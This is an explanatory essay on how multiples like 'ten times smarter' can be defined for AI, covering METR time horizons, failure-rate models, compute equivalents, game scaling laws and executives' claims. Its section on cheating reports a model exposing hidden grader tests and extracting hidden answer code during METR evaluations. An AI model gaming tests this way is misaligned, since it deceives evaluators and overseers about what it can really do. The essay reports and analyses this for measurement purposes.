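METR's current collection has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how these times are measured. METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5.

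METR uses estimates for the tasks that have no reliable timing. When METR (2026) announced the current collection in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Each model then attempts every task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length for people, and h and β are numbers fitted to each model. The formula resembles the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, but the slope β belongs to the model instead of the test. With natural logarithms, the odds of success are

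odds = (h / t)^β

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. For a model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1, the curve gives a success rate of 80% on half-hour tasks, 67% on one-hour tasks, 33% on four-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone. According to METR, AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

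### One pair of models, several multiples

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 719 minutes, about 2.5 times the 293 minutes of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. Both figures include a correction METR made in March 2026, after finding that a term in its fitting method had made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

At 80% success the multiple is only about 1.4. Odds of 4 to 1 give

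80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

which is about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6 and 50 for Opus 4.5. The multiple shrinks because Opus 4.6 has the shallower curve, so its success rate falls more slowly on long tasks but is less impressive on short ones. If both curves held at 90% success, the two horizons would be about equal. One multiple can describe two models at every success rate only if their curves have the same slope.

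The 80% figures aren't independent evidence. As METR (2026) explains in a January post, the success curve has only two fitted parameters and can't match results on easy and hard tasks separately, so results on hard tasks can change the 80% horizon.

Results on easy tasks can also affect the 50% horizon, and better results sometimes lower it. In a March review of its modelling choices, METR (2026) changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so that it reached 50% at a longer task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

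| Choice | Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Multiple of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method, 50% success | 11 h 59 min | 2.5 |
| All short tasks changed to passes | about 9 h | 1.8 |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 1.5 |
| Standard method, 80% success | about 1 h 10 min | 1.4 |

(The second and third rows keep Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes, since these choices generally change other models' 50% horizons much less.)

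The third row leaves out the tasks whose solutions are public. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. The drop came almost entirely from removing a few long machine-learning tasks that Opus 4.6 did very well on, and METR suspects it only shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

Of the curves METR tried, the one with a single slope shared by all models best predicted held-out results. With a shared slope, the ratio between two models' time horizons would be the same at every success rate. This curve puts Opus 4.6's time horizon at a little over eight hours.

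The mix of tasks matters even more when comparing models that are far apart. On METR's original 170 tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes, 16 times the 8.5 minutes of the November 2023 version of GPT-4. In METR's January table for the enlarged collection, the figures were 214 and 3.6 minutes, a ratio of 59, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131.

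Time-horizon estimates also have ordinary statistical error. In its January post, METR gave Opus 4.5 a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the author had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Opus 4.6's horizon of 719 minutes would be 3.4 times the first value but 1.8 times the second. Errors partly cancel when two models attempt the same tasks, so comparisons are somewhat more precise than estimates for a single model, but METR sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead.

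### When a model cheats

How evaluators treat cheating can matter more than any of these choices. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model tested with the same basic set of tools. In one case, the model hid code in its trial submissions that exposed the tests METR would use to check its answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

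| Treatment of cheating attempts | Horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval | Multiple of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h | 0.9 |
| Discard | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h | 6 |
| Count as successes | over 270 h | not given | over 22 |

METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures. This suits a customer who needs working software, but it may understate what the model could have done honestly. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model. Counting them as successes credits the model with solving a long problem when it only found the answer.

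METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models. That is good reason to disregard the largest multiple, but the evidence comes from outside the time-horizon test.

### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model of why success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an AI has the same small chance q of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. To finish a task of t minutes it must avoid such a mistake t times in a row:

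P(success) = (1 − q)^t

The 50% horizon is the t at which this equals one half:

h = log 0.5 / log(1 − q) ≈ 0.69 / q

| Chance of failure per minute | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 min | 22 min |
| 0.9% | 77 min | 25 min |
| 0.5% | 138 min | 45 min |
| 0.1% | 693 min | 223 min |

Cutting the chance of failure per minute from 1% to 0.5% doubles the horizon, although the chance of success per minute rises only from 99% to 99.5%. Cutting it from 1% to 0.1% makes the horizon ten times as long. Under this model, the failure rate would have fallen from about 0.24% a minute for Opus 4.5 to 0.10% for Opus 4.6.

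"Twice the horizon" would then also mean half as many failures per minute of work. The ratio between two systems' horizons would be the same at every success rate, because each system's 80% horizon would always be about a third of its 50% horizon.

METR's results don't closely fit a constant failure rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the original paper on the method, found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, and for Opus 4.6 the factor is about ten. GPT-5's results are also hard to reconcile with a constant rate. If a model had an even chance on each attempt, it would pass all of six attempts on only one task in 64, and fail all six on another one in 64. GPT-5 passed all six or failed all six on about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon, so many of its failures seem to come from tasks it can't do rather than from slips that could happen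 at any minute.

METR also tried a survival curve that generalises Ord's model by letting the failure rate change as a task goes on. It predicted held-out results about as well as the logistic curve, so the present data aren't enough to choose between the two. Ord's calculation is still useful for explaining how a small gain in reliability could produce a large gain in horizon.

### The argument from version steps

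A doubled horizon would mean doubled capability if capability were proportional to the horizon. One critic's argument against this takes the assumption literally and compares the gains of successive models:

1. Suppose capability is proportional to the 50% horizon.
2. The gain from one model to another is then proportional to the minutes added.
3. Everything up to and including Opus 4.5, from the first computers onwards, added 293 minutes.
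4. Opus 4.6 added another 426.
5. So Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance over Opus 4.5 than all earlier progress combined, by a factor of about 1.5.
6. That is not credible for a new version of an existing product, which METR added to its chart two months after the previous one.
7. So capability isn't proportional to the horizon.

Adding a constant to the first premise doesn't help, because the constant cancels when one horizon is subtracted from another.

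The factor of 1.5 depends on the success rate and the tasks used. At 80% success, Opus 4.6 added only about 40% as much as everything before it, and on private tasks it added about half as much. But Opus 4.6 is not the only model with a gain larger than all earlier progress. On the original tasks, METR estimated a horizon of 114 minutes for Claude Opus 4.1 and 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, so that step also more than doubled the total. Any quantity that keeps doubling gains as much in each doubling as in all its earlier growth. METR's estimates of the doubling time range from about seven months (2019 to 2025) to about three months (since 2024), so by this measure AI progress in each recent year exceeds that of all previous years combined.

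The sixth premise is the weakest because it relies on an impression of how big an advance was. If a town's population doubles every decade, the latest decade adds as many people as the town's whole earlier history, yet population is still a good measure of the town's size. A defender of the time horizon as a measure could say that capability has grown in the same way.

This reply is hard to maintain consistently, because the same reasoning would apply to people. A child who goes from the times tables to a doctorate would have become many orders of magnitude better at mathematics. Being "a hundred times better than the average expert" might also be much less impressive than it sounds, since an average physicist in 1915 might have needed far more than a hundred times as long as Einstein to find general relativity, if they could have found it at all.

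### Do human times create the exponential?

The horizon's exponential growth may come from the way people's working times depend on difficulty. Suppose the time a person needs is

t = k × 10^(difficulty − ability)

where k is a constant. Each extra unit of difficulty then takes ten times as long. For a fixed group of people, taking logarithms gives

difficulty = log₁₀ t + a constant

If an AI of ability C succeeds half the time on tasks of difficulty C, its horizon is proportional to 10^C. A steady gain of one unit of ability a year therefore multiplies its horizon by ten each year.

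Evidence supports the assumption about people. Psychologists find that the times people take to answer questions follow a roughly lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. In a common model of these times, a person's ability and a question's difficulty multiply the time.

METR similarly estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between about a third and three times the task's true length. On tasks from METR's own codebase, its engineers were about ten times faster than the people it had hired. Much of that advantage presumably came from knowing the code, and few people would call the engineers ten times as capable on that basis.

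How long a "two-hour task" takes therefore depends on who does it. If METR had hired people who were twice as fast at everything, every horizon would have halved and the ratios between horizons would have stayed the same. If faster people had instead saved a larger share of the time on long tasks than on short ones, the ratios would have shrunk too.

The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 no longer looks larger than all earlier progress in AI when it is measured by the share of tasks solved. That share rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the horizon, by about six percentage points per doubling. The step is about 1.3 doublings, which corresponds to solving roughly eight more tasks in every hundred.

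The logarithm of the time horizon isn't the true scale of capability, because equal multiples of the horizon don't mark equal steps even within METR's own collection of tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost linearly outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

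### Hours as a measure of value

The horizon is easier to defend as an economic measure than as a measure of general capability. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so an AI that can do eight-hour jobs instead of four-hour ones can replace a more expensive piece of work. Human time is the right unit for that purpose.

The value of an AI system may even grow faster than the length of the tasks it can complete. METR wants long tasks that nobody can easily split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault. It doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them separately. If a company can buy any number of one-hour jobs but can't assemble them into a finished product, an AI system that completes the whole project could be worth far more than the sum of those jobs.

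It could also grow more slowly than the horizon. Suppose a programmer spends half her working hours on tasks of up to two hours, and another 30% on tasks of two to eight hours. If an AI's horizon rises from two hours to eight, the tasks on which it has at least an even chance of success go from 50% to 80% of her working hours. That share grows by a factor of 1.6 while the horizon quadruples.

A 50% success rate is also too low for many jobs. METR points out that some work needs a success rate above 98% before it is worth automating, especially if mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to spot. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. METR also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. Even if people step in half as often, each failure may be more complicated and take longer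 to fix. Estimating how much AI would speed up research requires separate data on how people divide their time when they work with it.

METR mentions one result that challenges the economic defence more directly. OpenAI found that on SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid software jobs, a job's price didn't correlate with a model's success rate. Price ought to be a decent guide to how long a job takes, and METR says it still can't explain the result. If success doesn't fall as jobs get longer, a curve of success against length never crosses 50%, so there is no horizon to measure.

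### Other kinds of work

Horizons vary widely between kinds of work. METR found roughly similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of around two hours on software tasks and about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

Even in software, METR's tasks are better defined than most jobs. They come with complete instructions, need no knowledge of earlier decisions and have results that a computer can check. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or outside contractor could do in two hours, rather than someone who already knows the project. Because none of the tasks requires a conversation with a colleague, METR considers a three-year horizon poorly defined. It could mean doing a three-year project with regular feedback from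 a manager or doing it alone.

METR updated its tests in November 2026 and reported the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update responds to two of these problems by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

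In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can do. He finds that the length of tasks AI completed inside OpenAI at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. These data are biased because employees choose which tasks to hand over and may not try the longest ones, but they are still evidence against applying a multiple from METR's tests directly to ordinary research work.

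## Multiples defined by time, compute or money

Time can measure the gap between two systems as well as the length of a task. The gap is how many times as long the weaker system needs to reach the same standard on the same task. If A takes one hour and B takes four, A is four times as strong as B in this sense. This factor, k, is a resource equivalent. The resource can also be money or compute (the number of calculations a computer carries out).

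A resource equivalent doesn't require a scale of capability, because hours, calculations and dollars are already on ratio scales. The performance measure can be ordinal, since it only has to show when B has matched A. For example, squaring every score wouldn't change the points at which B matches A, so k would stay the same. However, each k applies only to one task at one standard of performance.

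### When one number is enough

Let r_A(p) be the amount of the resource that A needs to reach performance level p, and r_B(p) the amount that B needs. Then

k(p) = r_B(p) / r_A(p)

log k(p) = log r_B(p) − log r_A(p)

On a chart of performance against the logarithm of the resource, log k(p) is the horizontal distance between the two curves at height p. This distance is the same at every height only if B's curve is A's curve shifted sideways.

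Repeated attempts at a puzzle can meet this condition. Suppose B has a 20% chance on each try, the tries are independent, and a computer can recognise a correct answer. After n tries, B's chance of having solved the puzzle is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 59% after four tries. If A has a 59% chance on each try, one try by A is always worth four by B. B needs eight tries to match A's two (83%) and twelve to match A's three (93%).

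The condition fails if B lacks an ability that extra time can't supply. Here are some invented results for two systems on a set of programming tasks:

| Share of tasks solved | Hours A needs per task | Hours B needs per task | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 80% | 2 | 32 | 16 |
| 95% | 8 | never gets there | none |

When the required score is 60%, A is four times as good as B. At 80% it is 16 times as good, and a customer who needs 95% can't use B at any price. Averaging the first two multiples gives 10, which is wrong at both 60% and 80%.

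A multiple also depends on which resource is measured. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between a minimum and a maximum score. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. If the researchers each worked 40 hours at $100 an hour, the agents used ten times as many hours and cost about 2.25 times as much.

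A resource equivalent compares the hours or dollars each group took to reach the same percentage. Neither figure is one, because the two groups reached different results. The comparison is also narrow, since people chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

### Handicap matches in chess

Chess players sometimes even up a game with time odds, giving the stronger player less time. With engines, a tester can set the handicap exactly by limiting how many positions each side examines per move.

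Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a chess program for two and a half days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. He then played it against Stockfish 13 in matches of 100 games, with both sides on fixed budgets. At each of the program's search budgets, this was the closest match:

| Searches per move by Braun's program | Positions per move for Stockfish | Score of Braun's program | Stockfish's budget as a multiple |
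|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 48% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 45% | 50 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 52% | 10 |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 53% | 2 |

At the lowest level of play, Stockfish needed about 100 times as many positions as Braun's program needed searches, but at the highest level it needed only twice as many. A position and a search take different amounts of computing, so these multiples don't compare computing power. Converting to a common unit would multiply all four by roughly the same number, though, so they would still fall fiftyfold. Part of the fall may come from the settings of Braun's program. At its two larger budgets, it explored several lines at once to save time, so it chose some lines before it had the results of others.

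The program's own rating also rose less with each increase in its budget. Going from 100 to 1,000 searches added 469 points (about 141 per doubling), the next tenfold increase added 189 (about 57 per doubling), and the last added 137 (about 41 per doubling). Draws explain some of the slowdown, since they pull the odds towards even and became much more common at the larger budgets. Adam Hair described a related test in the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, in which he played the engine Gaviota against a copy of itself that searched twice as many positions per move. When he left out the draws, the gain per doubling shrank much less as play improved.

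### Compute and playing strength

Simpler games show a steadier relationship. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He used AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a program learns by playing against itself. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 rating points on every board size he tried.

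If rating rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in compute, then Bradley-Terry strength (the number whose ratios give the odds of winning) follows a power law in compute. Every 400 points multiplies strength by ten, so if a tenfold increase in compute adds s points, strength is proportional to compute^(s/400). For Hex, s is 500, so the exponent is 1.25. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) pointed out this connection and found an exponent of 0.55 for the games Connect Four and Pentago.

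| Game | Exponent | Strength after doubling compute | Expected score against a player with half the compute | Compute needed for ten times the strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 1.25 | 2.4 times | 70% | 6 times |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 1.5 times | 59% | 66 times |

So a player that is "ten times stronger" in its odds of winning might have needed 6 or 66 times the compute, depending on the game. Neumann and Gros don't know why the exponents differ so much. The cause may be the games or the design of the networks, since Jones made his larger networks deeper as well as wider.

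Jones describes his own result slightly differently, saying that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time. That would make the exponent exactly 1, so strength would be proportional to compute. He compares it to a game in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. This is the raffle behind the Bradley-Terry model, with one ticket per unit of compute. Jones treats the resemblance as a coincidence until somebody finds it in other games.

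Training compute can also replace compute used for searching during play. In Hex, a player trained with ten times as much compute played equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. The same improvement therefore corresponds to a factor of 10 in training compute or about 15 in search compute.

These power laws stop at perfect play. Once a Hex player makes no mistakes, another tenfold increase in compute can't make it stronger. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found that in checkers and in Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Other Oware programs trained with different settings got higher ratings, so the ones that declined hadn't reached perfect play. Neumann and Gros suggest that strength fell because both games tend to end in a fairly small set of positions, which therefore appear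 often in training. The largest networks became better at these late positions and worse at the early ones that matter more.

### Effective compute

Language models improve partly because developers use more training compute and partly because they find better methods. Effective compute combines the two as the amount of training compute that would have given the same performance without the better methods. If an older method would have needed ten times the compute to match a model's performance, that model's effective compute is ten times what its developer used.

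This is a resource equivalent, with the old method as the weaker system. Ho and colleagues used the capability scores behind the ECI to estimate how fast better methods reduce the compute needed. They assumed that a model's capability score C depends on its training compute F like this:

C = g × ln F + b

Better methods raise the intercept b but leave the slope g unchanged, so an old and a new method give parallel lines on a chart of capability C against the log of compute, ln F. If the new line is higher by Δb, the old method needs e^(Δb/g) times as much compute to match the new one, at every level of capability. Ho and colleagues found that b rose by 0.297 a year and used a slope of 0.168, which means that methods a year older need about 6 times as much compute.

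The estimate is very sensitive to the slope, which Ho and colleagues measured in three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation used a single training method for models of several sizes.

| Models used to estimate the slope | g | Yearly reduction in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times |

They distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. Their full range is 1 to 50 times a year.

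The lines may not be parallel either. Ho and colleagues had too little data to check. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Gundlach and others that much of the progress in methods saves more compute at larger scales. A new method might cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 in a small training run and 30 in a very large one. The effective compute of a large model would then depend on how the old method performs at a scale where perhaps nobody has tried it.

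"Ten times the effective compute" still has a definite meaning once the old method, the performance measure and the scale are fixed, even if the number is hard to estimate. But it doesn't imply "ten times as capable". The effect of a tenfold increase depends on what one measures:

| Measure | Effect of ten times the compute |
|---|---|
| Capability score | up 0.39 units, or about 9 points on the ECI |
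| Time horizon | about 4 times as long |
| Errors on a benchmark | about 30% fewer |
| Strength at Hex | about 18 times as high |
| Strength at Connect Four | about 3.5 times as high |

(The first two rows use the slope of 0.168 and a formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to link capability scores to time horizons. The third uses an estimate by Fogelson and colleagues that halving a model's errors takes roughly 90 times the training compute.)

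A lead in compute can also come to matter less in practice while the ratio stays the same. Suppose two chess programs have strengths equal to their compute budgets, 10 and 100, and play a person with a strength of 1. They score 91% and 99%. After both budgets have grown a hundredfold, they score 99.9% and 99.99%. One program still has ten times the compute and strength of the other, but the person could hardly tell them apart.

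Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap disappears in the long run on any measure with an upper limit, even if one developer's budget grows exponentially faster than the other's. On a measure without a limit, if its growth is reasonably regular, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. In base 10, that double logarithm is 1 at 10¹⁰ calculations and doesn't reach 2 until 10¹⁰⁰, so few measures grow that slowly. An engineer who checks an AI's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes would eventually see little difference between the two developers' models, but one who wants the AI to complete the longest possible task would still see a gap.

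Better methods also let developers run more copies of a model, run it faster or make it more intelligent, as Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* points out. It guesses that a tenfold gain in effective compute might allow three times as many copies and 1.25 times the speed, along with some improvement in quality.

### Faster code and faster work

Anthropic gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI system. The model has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

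The 52 has a definite meaning because it is a ratio of running times. Code that took 52 minutes now takes one. It doesn't mean that Mythos Preview is 17 times as capable as Opus 4, or 13 times as good as the researcher. Successive speed-ups multiply, so a 52-fold speed-up equals nearly three fourfold ones in a row. If each fourfold step took a person four to eight hours, the whole improvement would take about 11 to 23 hours. But people usually find the easy improvements first, so the later steps would probably take longer, and some researchers might never reach 52. The result also depends on how inefficient the original code was.

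If running this code takes up a tenth of a project's time and nothing else changes, a 52-fold speedup of the code makes the whole project only 1.11 times as fast.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer added 8 times as much code a day to the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the measure counts the quantity of code and ignores its quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

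Both of these figures compare the output from equal amounts of time, whereas a resource equivalent compares the time needed for equal output. The two kinds of measure agree if output grows in proportion to time, but not if the extra output is worth less. Some of the extra code went into jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, such as long-postponed clean-up work. The poll avoided this problem because it covered only projects that staff would have worked on anyway.

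### Faster research

The claim that "AI has doubled the speed of AI research" compares two rates of progress, so it needs a measure of progress with equal units, as does the claim that progress became 90% faster in 2024.

Redwood Research also describes measuring progress in years at the earlier rate. If AI systems improve as much in one year as they otherwise would have in five, research is going five times as fast. This is a resource equivalent in calendar time. In principle it needs only an ordinal scale, because it only requires recognising when the two histories reach the same level.

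Nobody can observe the history in which AI didn't help, so forecasters have to extend the old trend. If they extend it as a straight line, they again need a scale with equal units. They also have to choose the starting rate carefully. If AI was already speeding up research during the earlier period, a multiple of that period's rate understates AI's total effect.

The multiple also depends on which kind of progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained about 0.55 capability units a year, and that better methods alone would have given about 0.3. If AI doubled the rate at which methods improve, the total would rise to 0.85 units a year, or about 1.5 times the old rate. Their range for methods is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so overall progress could be 1.2 to 1.9 times as fast. Gains in effective compute multiply, so doubling the rate of improvement would turn a factor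 of 6 a year into a factor of 36.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration" of research. When it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross this threshold and was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. This judgment is compatible with a 52-fold speed-up on one coding task and with staff estimates that they produce four times as much, because neither figure measures how fast AI improves.

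Judgments of this kind can rest on little evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of Anthropic's entry-level researchers. The model had already reached the top of most relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. A survey that small could hardly distinguish a 1.5-fold speedup from a twofold one.

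## What people mean by "ten times smarter"

One running time or price can be a definite multiple of another. But when people in the AI industry talk about the future, they often apply multiples to intelligence itself, without naming a task or a unit.

### Masayoshi Son's factor of 10,000

Masayoshi Son, the founder and chief executive of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI 10,000 times smarter than the human brain. He gave this definition in an interview in Riyadh in October 2024, after wondering whether "super" meant 10 times or 100 times, according to the transcript in Wallstreetcn's *Super AI will be 10,000 times smarter than the human brain* (2024). He expected ASI by 2035 and listed its inputs as 400 gigawatts of power, 200 million chips and $9 trillion, but he gave no unit for smartness.

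The claimed factor has stayed at 10,000, but what it multiplies has varied. Reuters' *SoftBank CEO talks up artificial super intelligence ambitions* (2024) reported from SoftBank's annual meeting that June that ASI would exceed "human capabilities" by this factor. In Fortune's (2024) report of the same speech, the comparison was with the most intelligent person on the planet.

At a SoftBank conference in October 2023, Son also predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people in almost all areas, would arrive within 10 years and be ten times as intelligent as all of humanity combined (Reuters, 2023). According to CDOTrends' *Awakening the AGI God*, he predicted that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would arrive within 20 years and surpass human intelligence 10,000 times.

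Suppose the 10,000 refers to one person, and intelligence adds up across people. With 8 billion people, AGI would be 80 billion times as intelligent as an average person. That would make it eight million times smarter than ASI, which is supposed to be the stronger system. If Son meant all of humanity both times, ASI would be a thousand times smarter than AGI, which is more sensible. But then his 10,000 represents billions of times more intelligence than it does in the reports about a single brain.

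An early version of the claim used IQ. According to Fortune (2017), Son said in February 2017 that in 30 years computers would have an IQ of 10,000, which is 100 times the average person's IQ of 100. *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (Pressman, 2017) reported that Son predicted an IQ 1,000 times the average in the same speech.

Son came closest to an explanation in December 2025, when he met South Korea's president in Seoul. *Softbank’s Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (Lee and Hotham, 2025) quotes him as saying that the difference between a human brain and a goldfish "is 10,000 times", and that people will become the fish. He still didn't say what he was counting. He may have meant brain cells, since in 2017 he had compared the "brain cells" in chips with the neurons in a human brain. But an African elephant has about three times as many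 neurons as a person, and people don't conclude from this that elephants are three times as smart.

The goldfish comparison makes sense without the number. It means that ASI will be as much smarter than people as people are than goldfish, and listeners can picture that even though nobody has measured either gap.

Son's letters to investors leave out the 10,000 figure. In SoftBank Group's *It all began with a photo* (June 2025), he wrote that ASI "surpasses the human brain". In *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider* (2026), he wrote that it will "far surpass human intelligence", and that people should define it by its wisdom as well as its cognitive ability. So he probably uses the number for emphasis.

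### Sam Altman's logarithm

In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that an AI model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Those resources are chiefly training compute, data and the compute used to run the model. Altman gave no separate measure of intelligence.

Suppose a model uses 10²⁴ units of resources. Taken literally, the formula gives it an intelligence of 24, and ten times the resources would raise this to 25, an increase of about 4%. If we count resources in units a million times larger, the same change is from 18 to 19, an increase of nearly 6%. The percentage depends on the choice of unit, so only the differences between scores are meaningful, as with any logarithm of a ratio scale.

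"Ten times as intelligent" therefore has no fixed meaning on Altman's scale. With the smaller unit, it would require 10²⁴⁰ units of resources, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The larger unit gives a different amount, which is also impossible.

On Altman's formula, it takes a big increase in computing power to get a modest increase in intelligence, but it is easy to get the logarithm backwards. In the mailing-list post *OpenAI CEO*, Clark (2025) took Altman to mean that a small increase in computing power leads to a big increase in intelligence. Another list member, Brent Meeker, pointed out that logarithms grow more slowly than a straight line.

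Altman also claimed that the "socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential". Combined with the formula, this becomes a claim that doesn't involve intelligence at all. If value V grew exponentially with intelligence, and intelligence is the logarithm of resources R, then

V = e^(a × ln R) = R^a

for some constant a. Super-exponential growth is faster still, so value would eventually outgrow every fixed power of resources. That is a claim about what goes in and what comes out, and economists could test it. It also explains why Altman saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

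His remaining observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. This multiple is much better defined, because it compares dollar costs at a fixed level of performance. As an example, he cites a 150-fold fall in the price per token (a short piece of text) between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. That fits the claim less well, because two models can need different numbers of tokens to do the same job.

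### "In every field"

In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity could lose control of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes the phrase from his social media post.

The post also treats being smart and being capable as different things. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes Wang as saying that the gaps that keep AI from greatly surpassing people are "no longer intelligence" but "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". If he is right, a system could become much smarter without becoming much more capable, and there is no reason for the same figure of 1,000 to apply to both.

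### Six readings of one comparison

Suppose two systems, A and B, try the same 100 programming problems. A spends 4 minutes on each and solves 80. B spends 12 minutes on each and solves 40, but it also solves 80 when given 4 hours per problem. When customers compare the two systems' programs without knowing which system wrote them, they prefer A's 75 times out of 100. B's predecessor solved 36 of the problems.

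| What "N times smarter" could mean | Calculation | N |
|---|---|---|
| N times the test score | 80 / 40 | 2 |
| Odds of N to 1 in a contest | 75 / 25 | 3 |
| N times the output per hour | 12 / 2 correct programs | 6 |
| A lead N times as large as another lead | (80 − 40) / (40 − 36) | 10 |
| A resource equivalent of N, in time | 240 / 4 minutes | 60 |
| Emphasis only | none | "a lot" |

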